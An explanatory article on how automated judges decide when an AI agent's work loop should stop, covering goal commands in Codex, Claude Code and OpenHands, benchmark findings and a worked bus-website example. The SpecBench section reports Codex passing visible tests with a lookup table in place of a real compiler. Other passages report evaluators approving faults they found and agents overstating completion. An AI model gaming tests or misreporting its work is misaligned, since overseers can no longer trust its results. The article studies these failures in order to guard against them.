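# How an automated judge decides that an AI agent's project has stopped improving

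## What a stopping judge decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own, reading files, running commands, writing text or code, and looking at the results. Because the model can always suggest another change, anyone who leaves an agent unattended needs a way to decide when the work should end. A stopping judge is the model, program or combination of the two that makes this decision.

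Suppose an analyst at a city council has a rough draft of a report on whether to extend a bus route. At 10 p.m. she gives it to an agent and asks for a report of under 3,000 words that a councillor could base a vote on, with every figure traceable to a document in a certain folder. That request is the goal. The agent reads the draft, picks a weak spot, rewrites it and saves the file. Each such cycle is a round, and the draft saved at the end of it is a version. If a round takes ten minutes, the agent can finish 54 of them by 7 a.m. After each round, the stopping judge answers "go on" or "stop". The latest version may not be the best one so far. The best might be version 14, followed by forty rounds of changes that didn't improve it.

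*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes two loops. In the inner loop, the model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results until it announces that it has finished. In the outer loop, the harness (the software around the model) decides whether the work is finished. If not, it sends another message or starts a fresh session. The stopping judge belongs to the outer loop, and much of its job is deciding whether to accept the agent's announcement.

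### Reasons to end a run

A run can end because the work meets the goal. For example, a report might now be short enough, with figures that can be traced to their sources, for a councillor to vote on it. A run can also end because the work has reached a plateau, which means there is no good reason to expect more rounds by this agent, within this budget, to bring the work closer to the goal.

The goal may also be impossible, for example if it requires passenger numbers for a year in which nobody counted passengers. The failure is then easy to blame on the agent. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley says he had spent a month building a programming language with an agent before he noticed that his specification defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes. The agent had wasted a lot of time on the contradiction, and more rounds would not have helped.

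Last, the project may run out of money, time or rounds. Reaching such a limit does not show whether the work is good. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the feature that keeps its coding agent Codex working towards an objective, states that reaching a budget limit does not count as completing the objective.

A judge should record which of these reasons applied, not just that the project stopped, because the analyst's next step depends on the reason. If the report meets the goal, she sends it out. If the goal was impossible, she has to change it. If the budget ran out, she has to decide whether to allow more rounds.

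The two best-known goal commands cover these reasons unevenly. The Claude Code column below is based on *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent's goal command.

| Reason to end | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met | The agent marks the goal complete after checking it against evidence such as tests or logs | A separate model returns the verdict "met" |
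| Plateau | No status of its own; the user can write a "blocked" condition into the goal | No verdict of its own; the program halts the loop after several turns in a row without tool use |
| Goal impossible | The agent stops and reports what blocks it | The separate model returns the verdict "impossible" |
| Budget spent | The system moves the goal to a "budget-limited" state | The user adds a limit on turns or time to the condition; an exhausted credit balance also clears the goal |

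Users can also interrupt either program, and some technical failures end a run too, but neither event involves a judgment about the work.

The gap is in the plateau row. Claude Code's halt triggers when an agent does nothing but talk. An agent that spends all night swapping synonyms in the bus report never triggers it, because the agent edits a file every round. OpenAI's guide describes a similar halt for Codex, but that halt may no longer exist, because OpenAI's *Changelog* lists its removal in version 0.129.0.

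### A check and a forecast

The question "Has the work met the goal?" is about a version that exists. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that must bring a web service's response time below 120 milliseconds. The agent gets it from 180 to 135. Anyone can confirm that the goal is still unmet, despite the large improvement, by running the benchmark once, without knowing how the agent got there. The check may go wrong, because a benchmark can be noisy or a judge can misread a log, but the version still exists, so a second check can expose the mistake.

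"Will further rounds improve the work?" is a question about versions that do not exist yet. Let B be the quality of the best version so far, let Q be the quality of the best version that the remaining rounds would produce, and let c be the smallest gain worth paying for. The run has reached a plateau when

E[max(0, Q − B)] < c

where E stands for the expected value, an average over the ways the remaining rounds might go. The judge can estimate B from the drafts on disk. It has to predict Q, and Q depends on the agent and on how many rounds the budget still allows. The same draft at the same moment can be at a plateau with one round left and well short of one with thirty left.

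Past rounds are a weaker guide to Q than they seem. Suppose each further round has a one-in-five chance of a real improvement, independently of the others. Three rounds in a row will then pass without improvement about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten in a row about one time in nine, even though improvement was possible in every round. Real rounds are not independent. An agent that overlooked a flaw in round 12 will probably overlook it in round 13, so a run of rounds without improvement is more informative than it would be if rounds were independent, but nobody knows in advance how much more.

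When the judge forecasts "no further improvement" and stops the run, it also prevents the later rounds that could have proved the forecast wrong.

Ronacher argues that a harness needs only some signal that lets it continue, and that the signal can be subjective if it is useful enough to drive another iteration. That seems right for the decision to continue, because a wrong guess wastes only one round and the judge can decide again ten minutes later. The decision to stop requires a much higher standard, at least when nobody is awake to restart the run.

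The vaguer the goal, the more the judge has to rely on the forecast. OpenAI advises against using its feature when the finish line is vague, and gives "Make this better" as an instruction with no reliable completion condition. The yes-or-no check can never return a yes for such an instruction, so only the forecast or the budget will end the run. Most real requests are partly vague and partly checkable. The bus report's word limit is easy to check, but whether a councillor could base a vote on the report is a matter of degree, and the agent can keep improving that long after a lenient judge would have said yes.

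### Three plateaus that look alike

Suppose the judge scores every version out of ten, and the bus report scores eight every round from round 9 onwards. At least three situations can produce that constant score.

The work may have little room left to improve, in which case stopping is correct. The report is then about as good as the documents in the folder allow, and a better writer with the same folder would change only a few sentences.

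The agent may be stuck. A different model or a person could write a clearly better report, but this agent keeps returning to the same paragraphs. For example, the main table might use the wrong year's fares, and the agent never reopens the spreadsheet. Huntley's project got severely stuck when it had so many compilation errors that the list filled the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. The project could still improve a lot, but it needed help from outside the loop, so he gave the list to a different model, Google's Gemini, and asked it to write a plan for the original model.

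A score can also stop rising because the measure can no longer register gains. Suppose a report is scored on ten yes-or-no questions and earns eight yeses in round 9. The other two questions concern maps, which the folder does not contain. In round 15 the agent turns a muddled recommendation into a clear one, but the score stays at eight because none of the questions covers clarity. Software has the same problem once every test passes. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) warns that passing tests show that code does something, but people must still judge whether it does the right thing in a maintainable way. This third case is a plateau in the readings, but the work itself may still be improving. It belongs with the others because a judge that has only the readings cannot tell the cases apart.

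Stopping is right in the first case. In the second, it is right only for this agent as currently set up. In the third, it may cut off the most productive part of the night's run. Telling the three cases apart requires information beyond the score, such as a second agent's attempt or a different measure.

### Stopping too early and too late

A premature stop ends the run while the goal is unmet and worthwhile improvement is still possible. A judge that stops a stuck agent is therefore correct even if the report is unfinished. A late stop lets the agent continue after the work has met the goal or reached the plateau.

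Agents tend to stop too early when they judge their own work. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026) recommends explicit success criteria so that the agent does not have to decide what is "good enough" and end the loop early. A premature stop loses the improvement that the run would still have delivered, and in the overnight case it also wastes the remaining hours. If the judge accepts version 5 at 10:50 p.m., the project sits idle for about eight hours, and the report waiting for the analyst at 7 a.m. has no cost section. If she notices, she can resume from the saved file. Otherwise, she may trust the verdict and send the report out.

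Stopping late costs money because every round makes paid calls to a model. PHP Architect warns that a loop running unattended overnight can use up a significant amount of money, and adds that agents that run for hours drift from the goal.

A loop that runs too long can also damage the work. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) recalls Huntley describing "overbaking", in which such a loop starts to produce bizarre additions, such as support for post-quantum cryptography that no one had asked for. Ronacher describes a slower harm. Models tend to respond to a local failure with a local defence, and if every iteration adds one, the program becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. A long run also leaves someone a lot to read. After trying an agent on a large clean-up of existing code, Dex concluded that finding one small change in the morning is better than finding none or fifty.

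These are practitioners' accounts, mostly about code, and none of them measures how often extra rounds do harm. They do suggest when stopping late is harmful. Ronacher has had little success with loops on code he cares about, but he finds they work beautifully for performance experiments, where the machine tries something, measures it and discards the failures. An extra round there wastes only the time and compute spent on it. When every round's additions stay in the product, the additions from extra rounds accumulate, unless the loop keeps the best version so far and returns it.

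### From round limits to goal commands

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit, such as ten rounds. It needs no judge and guarantees that the project ends, but it takes no account of whether the work is improving. It can cut off a report that is still improving quickly, or continue revising one that was finished at round 3.

Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, has no exit condition. In its purest form, it is a single line of Bash, the command language of Unix systems, that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent. Dex saw Huntley present it at a meetup on June 19, 2025, and dates the blog post to July. Each pass starts with a fresh context window and does one item from a to-do list. Eventually, Huntley writes, the list runs out or the agent goes completely off track, and what to do then is "a matter of taste". He watched the list closely,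 often threw it out and had the agent write a new one. Huntley was therefore the loop's stopping judge. He names three states for the result (under baked, baked, and baked with unspecified latent behaviours), which roughly correspond to stopping too early, at the right time and too late.

According to Dex, Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin in December 2025. It used a stop hook, which is code that runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work. Dex disliked the plugin because he thought the point of the technique was to split work into small pieces with independent context windows, not to run forever.

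In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both built the loop into their products. OpenAI's changelog dates the `/goal` command in Codex to version 0.128.0, on April 30. Willison (2026) described the command that day in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, ending when Codex evaluates the goal as complete or the token budget runs out (tokens are the units of text providers use to measure usage). The changelog still described goals as experimental on May 7. General release followed on May 21, according to an OpenAI announcement reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) dates Claude Code's own `/goal` command, added in version 2.1.139, to that week.

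In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) writes that a year earlier, building a loop meant writing a lot of Bash and maintaining it forever, but that products now include the pieces. He adds that in Claude Code, the agent that wrote the code no longer grades it. By June 30, Anthropic was defining loops in general as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". Its example goal is to raise a web page's score on a quality test to 90 or above, with a limit of five tries.

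## Turning the goal into something a judge can check

A goal such as "raise the page's score to 90" needs no interpretation, because a program computes the score. But most people start with a vague goal like "make this website better", which someone has to rewrite before a stopping judge can use it.

Rewriting the goal takes five steps: stating the end result, naming the evidence that would show it has been reached, listing what must not get worse, setting the smallest gain worth another round, and hiding some checks from the agent.

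### State the end result

Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's goal command to name one measurable end state, such as a test result, a file count or an empty queue. An agent can carry on forever with "Revise the bus report" because it describes an activity. The goal could instead describe an end state, such as "A councillor could base a vote on the report", although the judge would still need evidence that this was true.

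A goal can also be too narrow or too broad. OpenAI warns that "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow, because the fault may be in other software the checkout depends on. "Improve the whole system" is too broad to audit. OpenAI prefers a goal that requires the whole checkout test suite to pass and the public interface to stay the same. For the bus report, "rewrite the cost section" would be too narrow if the error is in the fares spreadsheet.

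When the full result may be out of reach, the user should decide in advance what a lesser result would look like. OpenAI describes a run in which Codex tried to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about trading strategies learned by neural networks. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and matched a reference price, but the paper does not include the random seeds or the trained models, so an exact replay was impossible. If the goal had been "reproduce the paper", a judge could only have approved the run wrongly or kept rejecting it. OpenAI's goal was instead a report that separates reproduced results, approximate results, blocked results and remaining uncertainty. A judge can check whether evidence supports each entry in such a report.

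### Name the evidence

Anthropic also advises stating the check, such as "`npm test` exits 0", which means the project's test command finishes without an error. The evaluator behind the goal command reads only the conversation, so the agent has to print the result there.

Criteria for prose and data need the same precision. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which a second model grades an agent's work against a list of criteria (a rubric). It lists "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" as a good criterion and "The data looks good" as a bad one. The grader scores each criterion separately, and vague criteria make the scores noisy.

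Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, demonstrate that service on a one-page brief about the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. They gave the writing agent seven topics, including "named-operator economics". For that topic, the grader's rubric required a specific charging company's net income or loss, cited to the company's own annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The first draft cited a news article, and the grader rejected it. The second cited a press release that the company had filed on the regulator's website, and the grader rejected that too. The third cited the annual filing and passed, 13 minutes after the start.

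A judge with only the topic list would have accepted the first draft. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything by default. A grader told to check that a brief "covers" electricity charges can skim the page, find a paragraph on the subject and pass it. Nowicki and Bhat recommend making the grader find the section and confirm that it contains a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. Their evidence is a single run with no laxer rubric for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

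They also advise listing in the rubric the faults that the grader must ignore, because a grader that can object to style can find something wrong with every version and never return a yes. The rubric should rule out foreseeable shortcuts, such as replacing a dead source with a copy from another site. It should also define what counts as proof without prescribing a method, since a check tied to one command silently fails to run when that command is missing.

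Someone without a rubric can give a model a good example of the finished product, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria. The bus analyst could use an earlier report that councillors voted on.

### Evidence for matters of taste

No test can establish that a web page looks good. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an attempt to judge such work with written criteria, prompted by agents that confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

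The experiment, which Anthropic published on its engineering blog, therefore used two agents. A generator built a web page from a short request. An evaluator opened the page in a browser, clicked through it, took screenshots, scored it on four criteria and wrote a critique for the generator to use in the next round. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and lasted up to four hours.

| Criterion | What the evaluator looked for | Weight |
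|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with a distinct mood | Higher |
| Originality | Deliberate choices, as opposed to templates, defaults and typical AI patterns | Higher |
| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast, colour harmony and type hierarchy | Lower |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing | Lower |

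The heavier weights went to the criteria on which Claude's pages were bland by default. Claude already did well on craft and functionality. The weights corrected a weakness in one model's work, so they shouldn't be used as a ranking of what matters on web pages in general.

Rajasekaran calibrated the evaluator with examples and detailed score breakdowns, so that its judgments matched the author's preferences and drifted less between rounds. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same work, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic's Applied AI team add that the team used reference sites to convey its taste.

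The generator also received the criteria, and their wording changed what it made. Even the first-round pages, built before any critique, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", which Rajasekaran had meant as a standard, pushed the designs towards one particular look. Anyone who writes such criteria can easily test for this by generating a few first-round versions and looking for unwanted similarities.

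The scores rose over the rounds, then levelled off with room left to improve. Later versions tended to be better overall, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. In one run, the generator was building a website for a Dutch art museum. By round nine it had a clean, dark landing page, polished and roughly what Rajasekaran expected. In round ten it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

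A judge that accepted the polished page in round nine would have ended the project before that redesign. One case can't show how often a tenth round helps, and this generator was unusual because it had to choose after every evaluation between refining its design and starting a different one. Prabaker and Wilson report that the evaluator could also request a fresh start when scores stopped improving. In a loop like this, flat scores may mean that the agent can't improve its current design much further but still has others to try.

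Rajasekaran then applied the method to whole applications, with criteria for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and a version that fell below any of them failed. If the scores had been averaged, an attractive interface could have made up for a game that did not run.

In one test, a planning agent expanded a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into 16 features, to be built in ten blocks of work called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator challenged the proposal until the two agreed on a contract. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor. Because the agents settled each contract before the sprint's coding began, the generator could not fit the definition of "done" to what it had already built.

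Even with precise criteria, the evaluator was lenient in early runs. According to Anthropic's account, it found real faults, reasoned that they did not matter and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. Rajasekaran looked through the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its prompt to address them. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

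A single agent working alone produced a game maker whose characters did not respond to any key. The full system produced one with a playable game, but it cost more than 20 times as much. One author made these comparisons, using an evaluator trained on that author's taste, so we don't know whether other people would have chosen the same versions.

The agents later built a music program. The evaluator could operate all its controls but could not have judged the music even with better criteria, because Claude cannot hear. Prabaker and Wilson describe the program as well developed and the music as poor. When a judge cannot get the evidence a criterion requires, a person has to judge that criterion.

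### List what must not get worse

An agent can reach almost any target by damaging something the goal doesn't mention. Anthropic advises adding the constraints that matter, such as "no other test file is modified". In OpenAI's response-time example, a web service that is fast enough but fails its correctness tests has not met the goal.

In *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, Kenny (2026), a software developer, describes a loop in which every round is protected by a "floor" of automatic checks on everything the product already does properly. All of the checks pass at the start, and if one later fails, the agent's next job is to fix what broke. To decide what to improve, the loop sends the product a real user's request and identifies where the result falls short. After fixing a shortfall, the agent adds a check for the new behaviour to the floor, so later rounds cannot undo it unnoticed.

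Kenny also limits which files the agent can change. The agent may freely edit the product's code within its assignment. It may only propose some other changes, which a person then accepts or rejects. It may never change the approved requests, the starting data, the existing checks or the scoring rules. It also may not change a part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round, because it would then be judging its work by a measure it had just altered. This is one developer's practice, without a measured comparison, but the restrictions are a small inconvenience compared with a night's work that the agent evaluated against checks it had made easier.

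Constraints can also block the improvement. The constraint "Every figure stays traceable to a document" protects the bus report, but "Keep every paragraph" would prevent the cuts needed to meet a 3,000-word limit.

### Set the smallest gain worth another round

Neither Anthropic's advice on conditions nor OpenAI's list of what a strong goal contains includes a minimum gain. *Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a trial that shows how much money this omission can waste. Li asked Claude Code to raise a deliberately bad web page to a score of 100 on Lighthouse, Google's tool for scoring pages out of 100, but had added 2.2 seconds of artificial delay that the agent could not remove. The delay capped the score at about 89. The agent raised the score from 26 to 89 with the first $1.40, then spent the remaining $2.84, two-thirds of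 the bill, without improving it. Around the fifth try, the agent worked out that the goal was impossible, but the evaluator sent it back 14 times. With a minimum gain, a judge could have ended the run without deciding whether 100 was possible.

The minimum follows from two prices. If a round costs k and one unit of improvement is worth v to the user, a round has to bring an average gain of at least

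g = k / v

Suppose a round costs $2, including the time someone spends reading the result, and the user would pay $10 for one unit. Then g is 0.2 units per round, or one unit every five rounds. This also sets c, the threshold in the definition of a plateau. If the judge is deciding whether to buy n more rounds together, c = n × g, so five more rounds must be expected to yield at least one unit.

The judge should measure progress in units the user values, such as questions the report now answers. Words and edits are poor units because an agent can produce any number of them without improving the report. If two measurements of the same version differ by more than the gain in question, the judge has to combine several measurements to detect that gain.

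### Keep some checks hidden

An agent that can see a check may find a way to pass it without meeting the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this gap can be. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether it could join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test did all three in one query. The held-out tests required nothing beyond the specification, and every task had a reference program that passed both sets.

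Their measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model could get close to the maximum visible score, but held-out scores varied widely. One database passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not pass information to each other.

In the most extreme case, Codex was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the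 held-out ones. The search procedure selected versions by visible score, so it chose the table over the real compiler. A stopping judge that uses visible checks to pick the best version so far can make the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning the agent optimises the measure instead of the goal. The term fits the lookup table, but it fits the database less well, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time and an agent can fail at it without exploiting anything. The researchers found deliberate exploits to be rare. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to stop, because a perfect visible score would be misleading either way. The gap alone can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a judge needs the held-out score as well.

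Large projects were riskier. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). Extra rounds did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, included in the appendix, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The gap between success on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Later improvements therefore deserve more suspicion than early ones if the judge has only visible checks.

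Showing the agent more tests had mixed results as a remedy. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several other tasks changed little. The database result is based on only eleven held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

Human supervision did not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had built under continuous human supervision and that already passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. In most of the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite had checked only valid programs, so hidden checks should include cases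 that the work should reject.

SpecBench's design can also be used for reports and web pages, although its percentages apply only to programming tasks. The agent should know every requirement, and only the particular cases that test them should be hidden. If an agent fails a requirement nobody told it about, the failure shows only that the goal was incomplete. The judge must also withhold the details of any hidden case the agent fails, because once the agent has seen the exact question, the question is no longer hidden and someone has to write a replacement.

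### "Make this website better"

Suppose the city council also has a small website for its buses, and the analyst's first instruction to the agent is "make this website better". She needs to decide who it should be better for. The council's phone log shows that residents keep calling to ask about times and fares that are already on the site, so the end result she wants is that residents can find this information themselves.

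For evidence, she writes 24 questions based on the log and takes the right answers from the timetable spreadsheet. A separate agent with a phone-sized browser plays the resident. It starts each question in a fresh conversation, because an agent that had worked on the site would already know where everything is. She puts 12 questions in a file that the working agent can read and keeps the other 12 where it has no access. Then she writes this goal:

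> Residents can use a phone to find bus times, fares and service changes on this site. To show this, run the question test after every round and print the results. All 12 questions in the file must pass, with each right answer found within five taps of the home page. The Lighthouse performance score must be at least 90. The council will also test the site with other questions about times, fares and changes. Throughout the work, every existing web address must keep working, all times and fares must match the timetable spreadsheet, the accessibility score must not fall, and the browser must report no new errors. Change only the page templates, style sheets and text. Do not change the questions, the test or the spreadsheet. If something outside the files you may change prevents a check from passing, stop and report what you tried, what blocks you and what you need.

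The check for new browser errors comes from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, which also recommends clicking every changed button and taking screenshots before and after. To judge appearance, the analyst adds Rajasekaran's four criteria to the goal. Each is scored from one to five, with a threshold of three. She gives functionality the most weight because an original layout could make a timetable harder to find.

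The hidden questions test the same requirements in harder cases. A visible question might be "When does the first number 14 bus leave the station on a Saturday?" A hidden one might be "What do an adult and a child pay to reach the hospital on a Sunday with one change?", which combines fares, days and routes. Another might be "When does the 14 run on Christmas Day?" There is no service that day, and the site should make that clear.

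The minimum gain uses the same prices as before. A round costs $2, and each additional question that residents can answer for themselves saves the council $10 in phone calls. The five remaining rounds would cost $10, so the judge should continue only if it predicts that they will add at least one such question.

If version 8 passes all 12 visible questions but only 7 of the hidden ones, the goal is not met. The judge can tell the agent, without revealing the questions, that fares for journeys with a change are hard to find. If the Lighthouse score is stuck at 89 because the council's server is slow, as in Li's trial, the last paragraph of the goal lets the agent stop and report that the site needs a faster server.

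## Choosing the judge and what it may see

At the end of round 6, the agent working on the council's website writes, "All 12 questions pass and every old address still works." The analyst has set a precise goal, but something still has to check this claim against the site. She can let the agent check its own claim, have a second model read the agent's conversation, have a judge open the site and run the tests, or write a program that accepts the claim only if it comes with certain evidence.

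| Judge | What it can detect | Extra cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working agent | Anything it thinks of checking, since it has all the files and tools | Little beyond the checks themselves | It repeats in the check the mistake it made in the work |
| A second model that reads the transcript | Failed tests, skipped steps and bare claims, if the transcript shows them | One model call per check | It accepts output that looks right but does not match the work |
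| A judge that opens files and runs tests | Differences between the agent's report and the actual work | Several model calls, and a copy of the work to inspect | It looks in the wrong place or misreads what it finds |
| A program that checks required evidence | Any breach of a rule that someone wrote down | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write the rules | It misses whatever the rules leave out |

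### The working agent decides

In OpenAI's Codex, the agent that does the work also declares it complete. According to OpenAI's documentation, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. If the goal is still active when a turn ends, the program automatically adds another prompt, which Willison traced to `goals/continuation.md`. This prompt restates the objective and requires the model to audit the work against the evidence before declaring it complete.

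OpenAI lets the model start a goal and mark one complete, while the user or the system controls pausing, resuming, clearing and the budget limit. But no second model reviews the audit. *Follow a goal*, OpenAI's page of advice for users, says that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

An agent that audits its own work already knows where everything is and can rerun any test, but it brings the same misunderstandings to the audit that it had while working. If it read "every existing web address" as "every address in the menu", it will test only the addresses in the menu and find that they all work.

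In May 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported on a code migration that seemed to have succeeded, although several pieces had never compiled and nobody noticed for days. In the same article, Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr says that "the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done". That is one practitioner's opinion, and a test that an agent runs on itself can still be good.

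OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which an OpenAI employee gave Codex an empty project and asked for a complete design tool. Codex worked for about 25 hours and produced roughly 30,000 lines of code. The written specification had a "done when" section, and the plan listed acceptance criteria and test commands for every milestone. If a test failed, the agent had to fix the problem before moving on. The article describes the result as real and testable, though neither perfect nor ready for production. In a run like this, the agent decides when to stop, but much of the evidence comes from commands that clearly pass or fail. This was a single run reported by the vendor, with no second judge for comparison.

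### A second model reads the transcript

Claude Code gives the decision to another model. Suppose the analyst types `/goal` followed by her website goal, which may be up to 4,000 characters long. The goal is also the first instruction, so Claude starts work at once.

When Claude finishes a turn, the program sends the goal and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. On Anthropic's own service this is Haiku by default, and Anthropic describes its cost as typically negligible beside the cost of the work. The small model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

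- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and Claude takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records a failure, together with the reason.

VentureBeat's article mentions only two outcomes, done and not done, so older descriptions of the command may lack the third.

The small model cannot use tools, so it can't open the website, read a file or run the question test. If Claude ran the test and printed "12 of 12 passed", the small model can read that line. If Claude wrote that everything passed without running anything, the small model can notice that the output is missing. But if Claude tested yesterday's copy of the site by mistake, the small model can't tell from the printed result, which looks the same as it would for today's copy.

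You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this kind of judge as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the material under judgment and C is the context supplied with it, such as the criteria. If the site works in one case and fails in another, but x and C are the same in both, J cannot tell the cases apart, and a more capable model would not help. You et al. name two kinds of evidence that can be missing: the state of files, databases or screens that the log did not record, and outside facts that the model does not know. A judge of the bus website could lack both, for instance if the log omits an error page and the model does not know the adult fare.

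The same restriction affects the budget. A user who wants at most 20 turns adds "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude then reports its progress against that clause, and the small model judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached the limit. A program outside the conversation should enforce any firm limit on spending.

Claude Code also skips the evaluation if a command or a helper agent is still running in the background, and waits for a turn that ends with nothing running. Otherwise, a judge could reject a version simply because its tests had not finished. After 30 minutes of waiting, the program is due to ask Claude to read the background output and deal with anything that is stuck.

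The separate guard against stalled loops counts only turns without tool use, so it doesn't stop the agent that uses tools to swap synonyms all night. It can also halt useful work, for instance if an agent spends several turns drafting an argument in the conversation without saving it to a file. After a halt, the goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next message.

Users who want to check more than the conversation can write a Stop hook, the mechanism `/goal` is built on. A Stop hook can run a script after every turn, so the analyst could use one to test every web address on the site and prevent Claude from stopping while any of them fail.

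### A stricter reader of the same transcript

OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents. Its *Goal Completion Loop* describes a goal command that also asks a second model whether the agent has finished. This judge has a harder task because it must check the transcript for authoritative evidence, such as file contents, command output or test results, that proves the objective is complete.

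After each run by the agent, the judge returns a yes or no, a probability from 0 to 1 that the whole objective is provably done, and a description of what is missing. The loop sends that description back to the agent. By default, the loop ends with the status "capped" after ten audits without a yes.

Some details of the loop favour continuing when there is doubt. If the program cannot parse the judge's answer, it records a score of zero and treats the goal as incomplete. The loop also has no "impossible" status, so a correct judge would keep marking an impossible goal incomplete until the loop reached its cap.

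This judge is strict, but it reads the same kind of material as Claude Code's small model. OpenHands gives it the conversation as plain text, so it cannot open files to check their contents. Requiring evidence makes a bare claim of success less likely to pass, but does not protect against genuine test output that is out of date.

OpenHands says the judge should be independent of the agent's model, but its example runs both on separate instances of the same model. A new instance starts without the agent's long working context. It may still share the agent's blind spots, and it may favour the agent's work because the same model produced it.

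In Codex, the working agent declares that the goal has been met; in Claude Code, a small separate model does; and in OpenHands, a second model that the user chooses does. All three products check only whether the goal has been met, and other rules handle plateaus in progress.

Transcript judges have particular difficulty when success means finding nothing. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that its goal runs on heavily audited open-source software came back with "no bugs found" more than once. A careful search and a lazy one can both end with that result. The company treats it as intermediate and tells the agent in the goal to persist. It also gives the agent a file that defines a valid bug without explaining how to find one.

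That prevents an easy exit, but it makes the goal impossible if the software really has no bug of the required kind.

### A judge that opens the work

Rajasekaran's evaluator, which clicked through web pages before scoring them, could find faults that no transcript mentioned. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), published two years earlier, is the best-known early test of such judges. The researchers assembled 55 small software projects in which an agent had to build an AI system, such as a program that hides a word in an image. Together, the projects had 365 requirements, many of which depended on others. The researchers ran three coding agents on all 55 projects and saved the results.

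Three human experts then spent about 58 hours judging whether each requirement was met. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the judgments. The three experts spent another 28.5 hours debating their differences, and their consensus became the standard for evaluating the automated judges.

The inspecting judge was an agent with several parts. One part mapped the project's files and their dependencies, another found the files relevant to a requirement, a third read them, and the last decided whether the requirement was met. On work by a 2024 version of OpenHands, this judge agreed with the human consensus on 90.4% of requirements, while a plain model judge without these abilities agreed on 60.4%. Neither judge had the log of OpenHands's actions in this comparison.

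The plain judge's rate of agreement with the humans overstates how well it judged. The humans found that OpenHands had met about 43% of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 57% of the time. The plain judge approved only 11.5% of the requirements, so if it had been used to decide when to stop, it would have kept sending finished work back.

Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's parts one at a time. With only the part that answers the question, agreement was 65.0%. Adding the map of the project raised it to 76.0%, reading files raised it to 82.2%, and finding the right files raised it to 90.4%. Access to the work therefore helped much less until the judge could find the relevant place in it. For the bus report, a judge with a folder of 200 documents needs to know which one a figure came from.

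An added component that planned the next steps of the inspection proved unstable. Adding a memory of earlier judgments made the results worse, because one mistake led to others. A stopping judge faces this risk because it returns to the same project every round. If it wrongly accepted the fares table in round 4, it should not use that acceptance as evidence in round 5.

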